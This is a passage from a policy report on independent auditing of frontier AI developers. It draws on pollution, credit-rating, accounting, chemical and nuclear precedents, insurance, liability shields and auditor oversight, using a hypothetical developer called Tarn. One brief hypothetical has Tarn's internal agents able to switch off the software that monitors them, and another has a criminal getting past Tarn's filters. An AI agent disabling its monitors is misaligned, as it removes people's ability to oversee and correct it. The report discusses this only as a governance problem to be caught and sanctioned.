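An auditor with excellent access to a developer may still soften its findings to keep the developer's business. Under both the Illinois Act and the White House accord, the developer chooses its auditor, pays it, and can hire someone else next time. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, but a developer can still drop an auditor whose report it disliked.

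Suppose an auditor finds that Tarn's filters are weak, and can either say so plainly or write a mild report. Another contract would bring the auditor $2 million in profit. It expects a 90 per cent chance of renewal after a mild report and 30 per cent after a plain one, so the mild report is worth an extra (0.9 − 0.3) × $2 million, or $1.2 million. The mild report also carries a 5 per cent chance that someone will discover what the auditor left out, which would cost it $10 million in penalties and lost clients. That is an expected cost of $0.5 million, so an auditor who cares only about money will write the mild report.

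The table shows how the calculation changes with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Gain from a mild report | Expected cost | More profitable report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn decides on renewal | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Mild |
| Tarn also buys consulting worth $3 million in profit, and would stop if it dropped the auditor | $3 million | $0.5 million | Mild |
| Tarn decides on renewal, but spot checks raise the chance of discovery to 20 per cent | $1.2 million | $2 million | Plain |
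| A third party decides on renewal and ignores the verdict | Nothing | $0.5 million | Plain |

Real auditors also care about doing good work, and few would lie outright. But an auditor can be lenient without lying, by narrowing its tests, describing a weakness gently, or accepting a redaction it could have disputed.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best experimental evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state pollution control board. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the board's help.

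The existing system had formal safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for false reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, when a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

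The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233, which they chose at random:

- Assignment: each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
- Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
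- Back-checks: staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Accuracy pay: in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 7 per cent of these plants as over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Auditors had placed 73 per cent of the plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found 19 per cent. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

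The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more honestly at the plants under the new ones, so the improvement did not come just from recruiting more honest firms. Some misreporting continued. Auditors under the new rules placed 39 per cent of particle readings in the narrow band, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

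A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The average reduction is also partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

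The dirtiest plants probably responded most because an honest audit was more likely to bring them the board's harshest penalties, a closure notice or disconnection from utilities. The board seldom used these against plants slightly over the limit, but it used them over 70 per cent of the time for readings more than ten times the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment shows that they worked as a package but not how much each contributed. Some separate evidence supports accuracy pay. When this pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. However, the researchers did not randomise who received it, so something else that changed at the same time may explain the jump. They also found tentative signs that a recent back-check made auditors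 more accurate at plants under the old rules.

The data do not isolate the effect of random assignment or of the central pool. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could take the higher pay and change nothing if nobody checked the work. Back-checks would only weakly deter lenient auditing if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep attracting clients. And an assigned auditor would still skimp on tests if the fee did not cover their cost.

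The researchers also raised the money in the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test a fund that the industry pays into and may try to influence.

Pollution is also easier to check than AI safety. A college could repeat a pollution measurement with the same method and compare the two numbers. A second evaluator could similarly repeat an attack on Tarn's filters, but has no instrument for measuring whether Tarn's overall risk is acceptable. Paying auditors for accuracy would therefore work for repeatable tests but hardly at all for judgments about overall risk.

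### Credit ratings and Arthur Andersen

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury et al., 2026) describes how a bank that did not get AAA, the top grade, from one agency would go to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed.

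Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that found signs of this bias in the ratings. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more commercially minded team that issued ratings. The gap between the teams predicted later downgrades, which suggests the agency knew enough to issue more accurate ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake. Neither study shows how much of the crisis resulted from biased ratings, but the second finding is what the calculation about Tarn's auditor would predict.

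In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that leniency made business sense for the agencies. A strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for leniency came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron while also earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client. The fees gave Andersen a motive, but that motive may not explain every bad decision its auditors made. After Enron collapsed, Andersen's other clients left, and the firm did not survive. It lost far more than Enron had ever paid it, but the risk of that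 loss had not kept it honest. Even a huge penalty does little to deter misconduct if the people doing the audit do not expect anyone to find out.

### What AI evaluators have to lose

Many AI evaluators take no fees from developers but still depend on them for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator who worked on the state's auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (*'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Her account is second-hand and she did not name the evaluators, but METR has said something similar about its own work.

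In its pilot study of four developers in early 2026, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before approving the use of its private information. METR said that its work relies on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the study's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to dispute. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. Leaving out a weak claim is often good practice, but an evaluator might bias its report by demanding more evidence for unflattering claims than for flattering ones.

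METR depends on donations, but it also uses large amounts of free computing on developers' models and has a small contract with the European AI Office. In a forum post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from developers' employees below senior level, as long as these made up less than half of its funding, and that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses donations from employees of frontier developers.

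Some of METR's ties to AI companies are personal. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff and that some people on one project had close relationships with such staff. METR also acknowledged that free access to models encourages "a cordial relationship".

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage founded to promote outside audits, accepts money from people who work at developers. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, including donations from current and former employees below executive level. Brundage said these donors "would love to see more accountability". He may well be right, but a developer's employees often hold shares in it, and outsiders cannot easily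 tell which donors want a tough audit.

Evaluators who need access also have little power to insist on better working conditions. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release but gave it four. Under the voluntary standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

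### A common fund and assigned auditors

Kalkar and colleagues propose that a law should make developers pay into a common fund. An administrator, whom neither the developers nor the auditors could help govern, would choose and pay the auditor for each job. If Tarn needed an audit, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. Licensed auditors submit plans for the work.
2. A committee rejects those without the necessary skills, security or staff, and compares prices only among the rest.
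3. If several qualify, the committee rotates the work or picks a winner under published rules.
4. Tarn may object that an auditor has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but cannot pick a replacement.
5. The fund pays as the auditor completes each stage, provided that it followed its plan and justified any changes.

Auditors would not earn more for reaching a favourable result or for finding more failures. The fund would also keep a reserve to pay for repeat audits, and neither the developers nor the original auditor could block these audits. An outside party would assign auditors and their work would be independently checked, as in Gujarat, but the Gujarat practice of paying auditors for accuracy would be left out.

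Compulsory industry fees already pay for some public regulation. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their clinical trials. Voluntary funding is less secure because contributors can stop giving. Meta finances its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, through a trust that initially received $130 million over six years. Meta cannot take that money back, but the board needs Meta to keep adding to the trust. An AI fund that relied on voluntary contributions from a few large developers would have the same weakness.

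The main objection to a compulsory fund is that it moves the conflict of interest to whoever controls the budget. Developers who could no longer choose their auditors could still lobby for fees too low to fund a thorough audit. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute too, and Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Public money would reduce dependence on industry, but a government that wanted its country's developers to succeed might also prefer mild reports.

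Having a third party assign auditors is the most direct way to remove the reward for leniency. Scholl objects that assigning them at random would also remove the competition that is supposed to make them invent better tests. The committee that Kalkar and colleagues propose could reward good work by considering reviews of each auditor's past audits, but it would have to judge quality well, and its members might favour familiar firms. Random assignment is harder to manipulate but can give a difficult job to a mediocre auditor. Since only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI, a lottery among those with the right skills may be a reasonable compromise.

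### Fixed terms, consulting bans and several auditors

A fixed term protects an auditor from dismissal. If Tarn had to keep its auditor for four years and could not renew the contract, the auditor could write a harsh report in the second year without losing the next two. But a ban on renewal does not remove the incentive to please other clients. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, because plants still chose their auditors and a lenient auditor could find work elsewhere.

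Changing auditors also wastes what the previous auditor learned about the client. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to understand a client, as it certainly would with a frontier developer. After Enron, three former SEC chairmen supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically. Congress did not adopt the idea but created a new body to oversee auditors.

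Congress also restricted the consulting that auditors can sell to the companies they audit. A similar rule for AI would keep a firm from having a large consulting contract to lose if it gave a developer an unfavorable result on a small audit. Accenture, for example, has agreed to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but also works with Anthropic to promote AI tools to businesses. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators avoid significant commercial ties with the developers they assess and keep full editorial control.

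A ban on every connection would exclude too many experts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers it impractical to exclude everyone who has had a connection to a frontier developer. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers. A rule against current consulting and shareholdings is easier to meet than one against past jobs or friendships. But even an auditor that sells only audits may want its contract renewed.

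Several auditors could check one another. If each of four auditors has a 30 per cent chance of missing a problem, and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all four miss it is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. But if the developer withholds the same evidence from all of them, they may all miss the problem for the same reason.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI set different terms for each and in many cases can approve the members of the team. Transluce, for example, has access only to the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The four may still find more than one would, but they cannot easily repeat one another's work without similar access. The main objection to using several auditors is that giving them all full access would take more of the developer's time and increase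 the risk of leaks.

### Could insurers do better?

The Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, would have insurers assess developers instead. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers article that the institute republished, argues that verification organisations have a reason to be lenient when developers choose and pay them. If the law required developers to hold liability insurance, insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. An insurer that overlooked Tarn's weak filters might have to pay for the resulting harm, so it would want a strict inspection before setting a price. It could also charge Tarn less for better safeguards.

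Insurers may also invest in safety measures that no single company would pay for. In LawAI's example, a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but has no reason to count that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole street does have a reason, because it pays for every house that burns. Similarly, an insurer covering most frontier developers might fund research that makes all their models safer.

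An earlier proposal by Trout (2024) would make developers pay into a disaster insurance programme every time they trained a model above a certain size. The fee would depend on the risk, which Trout suggests measuring by computing power. Computing power is easy to measure, but a fee based on it alone would not fall if a developer improved its safeguards.

Insurers can price a risk only if they can assess it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that insurers often cannot tell which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards they describe exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify such claims. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have already asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according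 to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. These examples mostly concern businesses that use AI. An insurer covering a developer could demand access as a condition of the policy, but it would then need its own auditors and would face the same shortage of experts.

Catastrophes are harder still, because an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit. Suppose Tarn has $5 billion of cover, and its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but the insurer's expected payment is only $5 million. Eliminating the risk for $50 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost the insurer ten times what it saved. Raising the limit would help, but one disaster could then bankrupt the insurer, especially if a flaw shared by several models led to claims against several developers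 at once.

Investors could take on some of this risk through catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests regulators could require. Tarn would make regular payments to investors, who would put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurred. The money would be available when victims needed it, whereas a bankrupt insurer couldn't pay them. But investors can lose only what they put in, so a $20 billion bond would leave most of a trillion-dollar disaster uncovered. Investors would also need someone to assess how dangerous Tarn's models are, and if Tarn chose and paid that person, the original conflict of interest would return.

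## What happens when an auditor finds a failure?

Suppose Tarn's auditor discovers that Tarn's internal agents can switch off the software that monitors them. Depending on the scheme, the consequences could range from a report that only a manager sees to the model being taken out of use. The table lists the possible consequences from weakest to strongest. The times are rough estimates, except for the two legal deadlines.

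| Consequence | Who has the power | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Private report to management | The auditor | The same day |
| Report to the board | The auditor, if it has direct access to the directors | Days, or at the next meeting |
| Publication | The developer, or the auditor if its contract allows | Weeks; Illinois gives the developer 30 days |
| Notice to government | The auditor or the developer | Days; the FRONTIER Act would allow 72 hours for an imminent catastrophe |
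| Loss of certification | The certifier, or the agency that licensed it | Days to months, depending on rights of appeal |
| Fine | An agency, a court or an SRO | Months to years |
| Suspension of a model | The developer, or an agency or SRO with power to order it | Hours for the developer, days or weeks for anyone else |
| Exclusion from the market | An agency that issues licences, or an SRO under an agency | Months to years |

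Fines and exclusion are slow because the accused company gets a hearing and usually an appeal. A fine two years later might persuade Tarn to monitor its next model properly, but it would do nothing about agents that are running unmonitored now. To deal with those agents, someone has to be able to suspend or restrict the model, for instance by forbidding the agents to run without a person watching. If only Tarn can do this, the auditor needs quick access to a director or executive who will.

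The strongest sanctions may also be hard to use. FINRA can expel one small broker without customers noticing, but excluding one of about a dozen frontier developers would disrupt thousands of businesses. The developer would know that a regulator might not dare to exclude it. Harsh penalties also give developers more reason to hide problems and auditors more reason to hesitate before reporting them.

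The White House accord has no penalties of its own. The Cato Institute worries that the government could improvise a penalty by using export controls as a de facto market ban, and cites the government's treatment of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models as an example. A company cannot plan for such a sanction or know how to get it lifted.

### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has tried self-regulation without real sanctions. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public blamed the whole industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It had ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution prevention and emergency planning.

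The codes required companies to take certain steps but didn't specify the results. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each set its own target, and a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership, but had never done so because a company failed to follow the codes.

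King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared the programme's members with other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, of which 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 by 1996. The law required plants to report their toxic emissions, and King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each plant was above or below that.

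Companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not. After 1990, members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The study found no sign that joining made companies better, though it does not establish that joining made them worse. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same years, so a before-and-after comparison of members alone might have made the programme look like a success.

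King and Lenox think some companies joined for the reputation and then did little. They acknowledge that members may instead have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were.

Self-regulation may, however, reduce accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001. To separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that did not, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which made firms more likely to join but, they assumed, did not affect accidents. They estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show a benefit,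 but its size is very uncertain.

The results may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Companies may use good advice when it protects them, even if nobody enforces it. By the same logic, AI developers might readily adopt one another's methods for preventing model theft but be slower to adopt costly protections against harm to strangers.

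The association later required its members to complete outside audits by the end of 2007. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

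According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study by Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, auditors certified that a company had a management system and was making progress, but certification required no particular level of emissions. The draft adds that government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, so certification may have had little left to add. The study's result is still a warning for compliance audits of AI developers, which can also fail to measure the danger itself.

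In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says that effective programmes tend to have impartial evaluation and outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation. Like early Responsible Care, the AI accord has vague standards and no penalties, but it requires an outside auditor from the start. There are also far fewer AI developers than chemical companies, so a careless one is easier to notice. But no law requires AI developers to report a measure of danger comparable to a plant's toxic emissions, and a dozen companies are too few for researchers to repeat King and Lenox's comparison.

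### Promises to self-police under the Clean Air Act

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examined when companies keep a promise to regulate themselves. It studied American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and corrected their own violations, and some plants had committed to doing this.

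Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to follow through if they had committed without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

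A company that promises something only to escape a particular penalty may do the minimum once the threat has passed, whereas continuing inspections give it a reason to keep complying. This could explain why inspections helped and explicit threats did not. However, the plants were not randomly assigned, and those that volunteered without a threat may already have been more conscientious.

Frontier AI developers have made similar promises, but no American agency routinely inspects them. Environmental regulators already had the power to enter the plants and knew what a violation looked like. If the finding about poor compliers also holds for AI, a voluntary scheme would work worst at the developers that most need it.

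### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes how it works. Teams that include staff from other nuclear companies visit each plant and compare it with objectives that often go beyond the law. In 2006, the industry lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these visits. INPO gives each plant an overall numerical rating and a list of things to improve, and later checks that the company has dealt with them.

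Each plant's report is confidential, but the industry's collective insurer can read it. If a company does not respond, INPO's chief executive can approach the company's chief executive and then its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, which would make insurance harder to get, but as of 2007 it had never done so.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency that licenses plants and can shut them down. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, INPO has to make sure the NRC is told. King and Lenox note that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered it to close. They suggest that INPO may have succeeded because of such enforceable sanctions.

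Plants did improve. In the early 1980s, a typical plant produced 63 per cent of its maximum output and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007, the median output was above 91 per cent, most plants had no automatic shutdowns, and industrial accident rates had fallen to a seventh of their earlier level. These are INPO's own figures, and they cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO rather than from federal regulation or greater experience. Every operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

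The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how slowly this system could work. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a January 1988 letter, which an executive at the plant's owner forwarded to the NRC (Austin, 1988). In December 1984, INPO found that the plant's performance was declining and told the two most senior executives. A year later, it gave the plant its lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive and met him privately, and an INPO team made an extra visit.

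In October 1986, INPO raised the plant's rating by one step. Five months later, the NRC shut the plant because operators were sleeping on duty. The NRC (1988) testified that this behaviour was pervasive and that supervisors had known about it. According to Pate's chronology, INPO first briefed directors in August 1987, after the shutdown and at the directors' request. When INPO later presented more problems, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether INPO's team realised that the company had just reorganised.

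INPO had identified the bad management more than two years before the shutdown, so lack of expertise was not the main difficulty. Its private warnings went to the executives responsible for the problem, who became defensive. The NRC was also slow to act after criticising the plant's management in June 1986, but unlike INPO, it had the power to close the plant.

Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and a disaster at one could damage them all. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies must also each contribute if the damages from a serious accident at another company's plant exceed that plant's insurance. Devanney, a blogger who thinks INPO does better inspections than the NRC, argues that this arrangement gave the companies a strong reason to police one another.

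AI developers have no such shared insurance. They also compete much harder than nuclear companies did in INPO's early years, when most utilities sold electricity at regulated prices in their own territories. An engineer from one plant could help another without their employer losing customers, but an OpenAI researcher who inspected Anthropic might learn things worth billions of dollars. An AI version of INPO would probably need inspectors who do not work for rivals.

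After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). The NRC closed Peach Bottom, so copying INPO for AI without the NRC would leave out the regulator that can order a shutdown.

### One lawsuit under three rules

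Schemes can also reward developers that pass, usually with some protection in court. Laws can provide this protection in at least three ways, and a certificate's value to the developer depends heavily on which one applies.

Suppose a criminal pays for access to Tarn 3, gets past its filters and uses it to attack a hospital's computers, which costs the hospital $40 million. Tarn held a valid certificate, but two months earlier an employee had warned managers about the weakness in the filters, and they had postponed fixing it. The hospital sues for negligence. Normally, it would have to prove that Tarn failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss.

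**Immunity.** The hospital loses once Tarn shows that it was certified, and it may never see the employee's warning. The original AI version of California's SB 813 would have made certification a complete defence in this way. Ball's proposal would also protect Tarn, because a customer misused the model, unless the court found that postponing the repair was reckless or grossly negligent, so the hospital's lawyers would try to prove that it was. Ball's protection covers only tort claims, so Tarn could still face suits under civil rights or consumer protection law.

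Under a **rebuttable presumption**, the court starts by assuming that Tarn took reasonable care, but the hospital can use the employee's warning to show otherwise. The next version of SB 813 took this approach. If ordinary proof is enough to overcome the presumption, it gives Tarn little extra protection, because the hospital already had to prove carelessness. If the law demands unusually strong proof, Tarn may be almost as safe as under immunity.

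Under a rule that treats certification as evidence of care, the jury hears about both the certificate and the warning and decides how much each matters. It might give a January audit little weight if an employee reported the weakness in June. The final version of SB 813 contains such a rule.

AI Frontiers reports that under Connecticut's pilot, certification by an approved organisation would help a company in court but not shield it entirely. The hospital could still win under the pilot, though Tarn's certificate would make this harder.

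### Do shields reward safety or remove a deterrent?

A voluntary scheme must give developers a reason to join, since audits cost money and may reveal embarrassing facts. Protection from lawsuits is one such reason, and it costs the government almost nothing. It also gives developers more certainty. "Reasonable care" has no settled meaning for frontier AI, so a company may learn what it required only after losing in court. Ball would require a heightened standard of care in exchange for protection, so certified developers might be safer than under ordinary liability.

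The objection is that a developer has less reason to fix problems if lawsuits are less of a threat. Suppose repairing the filters would have cost Tarn $3 million and cut the chance of an attack like this one from 20 per cent to 5 per cent that year. The repair would have reduced the expected loss by 0.15 × $40 million, or $6 million, so it was worth making. Assume also that a hospital could not have won a lawsuit if Tarn had made the repair. If Tarn skips it, Tarn's expected bill is $8 million (20 per cent of $40 million) multiplied by the hospital's chance of winning. The chances in this table are invented.

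| Rule | Hospital's chance of winning | Tarn's expected bill | Does the $3 million repair pay for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, no certificate | 60% | $4.8 million | Yes |
| Certificate is evidence of care | 50% | $4 million | Yes |
| Certificate creates a strong presumption | 30% | $2.4 million | No |
| Certificate gives immunity | 0% | Nothing | No |

A good certifier could restore the incentive by requiring the repair and withdrawing the certificate if Tarn refused. Without the certificate, Tarn would lose its protection against every later claim, which could cost it far more than $3 million. But the certifier has to know about the weakness, and in this example only Tarn did. A shield would be safer if it did not cover problems that the developer knew about and failed to disclose or fix promptly. That exception would let the hospital recover its losses here, but it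 would remove some of the certainty that makes a shield attractive.

The effect of a liability shield also depends on the size of the harm. As Thomas argues, developers already discount disasters too big for them to pay for, so a shield against those claims removes little deterrence. A shield removes the most deterrence for losses like the hospital's, which are large enough to sue over and small enough for Tarn to pay. Those victims would bear their own losses in exchange for better protection against catastrophes, and whether they get that protection depends on the quality of the audits. While audits of frontier developers remain as limited as they are now, treating a certificate as evidence seems the best of the three rules, because a court can give a weak audit little weight.

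### When is a broken promise deceptive?

A developer with no legal duty to be audited can still break the law by misleadingly claiming that it was. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and concerns something that matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

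Suppose Tarn's website says that an outside firm tests every model before release. If Tarn releases a model without the test and leaves the statement up, the FTC has a fairly strong case, especially if hospitals or banks chose Tarn because of the statement. The FTC would have a similar case if Tarn kept advertising a certificate that had lapsed. But a statement that Tarn "takes safety seriously" is probably too vague to prove false.

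Promises about the future are harder to challenge as deceptive. If Tarn announces in September that it will hire an auditor by the end of the year and then misses the date, it may have meant what it said and failed for reasons it could not foresee. The FTC's case would be stronger if Tarn had never planned to hire anyone, had no reasonable basis for the date, or let customers keep believing the auditor was at work. A company that openly withdraws a promise before acting differently is also harder to accuse of deception, although people who relied on the promise may still feel misled.

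Enforcing the White House accord this way, as the Cato Institute suggests, would be uncertain and slow. A first case often ends with an order to stop the deception, and large fines usually come only if the company breaks that order. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating a 2012 order about its privacy promises. The FTC would also have to decide to bring a case against companies whose commitments the president had personally welcomed, though state attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer protection laws.

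An auditor's report could make a deception case much easier, since it may record the difference between what a developer promised and what it did. But deception law cannot make the promise stricter. A promise that filters will stop 99 per cent of attacks creates more legal risk than a promise of "robust" controls, so cautious lawyers will tend to recommend the vaguer one.

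## Who oversees the auditors?

An auditor's opinion may determine whether a developer can release a model or whether a victim wins a lawsuit, so somebody has to check that auditors work carefully. Overseers have five main tools:

- Entry requirements: auditors must show that they have the skills, methods and independence to do the work. California's register will ask for much less than a federal licence under the FRONTIER Act would.
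- Professional standards: rules set how much evidence an auditor needs before giving an opinion, and what records it must keep.
- Re-inspection: the overseer checks a sample of finished audits or repeats some of the tests.
- Penalties: the overseer can fine an auditor or limit the work it may take on.
- Withdrawal: an auditor that keeps doing bad work loses its licence.

Entry requirements for AI auditors are still unsettled. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who audit AI, evaluate models, write standards or train auditors. The interviewees agreed that auditors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of managing risk, but did not agree on how much of each they need or who should accredit them. Groves and colleagues recommend certifying people in separate tracks. This would suit frontier AI, where someone skilled at breaking filters may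 know little about corporate management.

### How the accounting board inspects audit firms

After Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and discipline them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. Firms must register with the board before they audit a public company and must submit a statement of their quality-control policies, according to the SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards*.

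Thomson Reuters reports that the board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones every three years. Inspectors review only some audits, choosing most because they seem risky and a few at random, according to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026). In 2025, they reviewed 64 audits at each of the Big Four.

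The most closely watched finding, called a Part I.A deficiency, means the auditor did not gather enough evidence to support its opinion. It does not necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, as the PCAOB (2026) notes in its report on Deloitte. An inspector of AI audits could similarly find that an auditor had barely tested Tarn's filters, even if the filters worked well.

Firms see a draft of the report and have 30 days to dispute it. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay private if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. In March, the PCAOB (2026) published such criticisms of a firm that had not fixed them in time.

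The table shows the percentage of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, from Ho and Flook.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21 | 14 | 5 |
| EY | 37 | 28 | 5 |
| KPMG | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| PwC | 18 | 16 | 9 |
| Big Four combined | 26 | 20 | 8 |
| BDO | 86 | 60 | 34 |
| Grant Thornton | 54 | 48 | 33 |

### Did the audits improve, or did the inspectors go soft?

EY credits its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years in the board's legal office, is sceptical in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have fallen to 14 or 17 per cent, depending on the starting year. It fell to 8 per cent, and Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the fall at 1 in 14,000.

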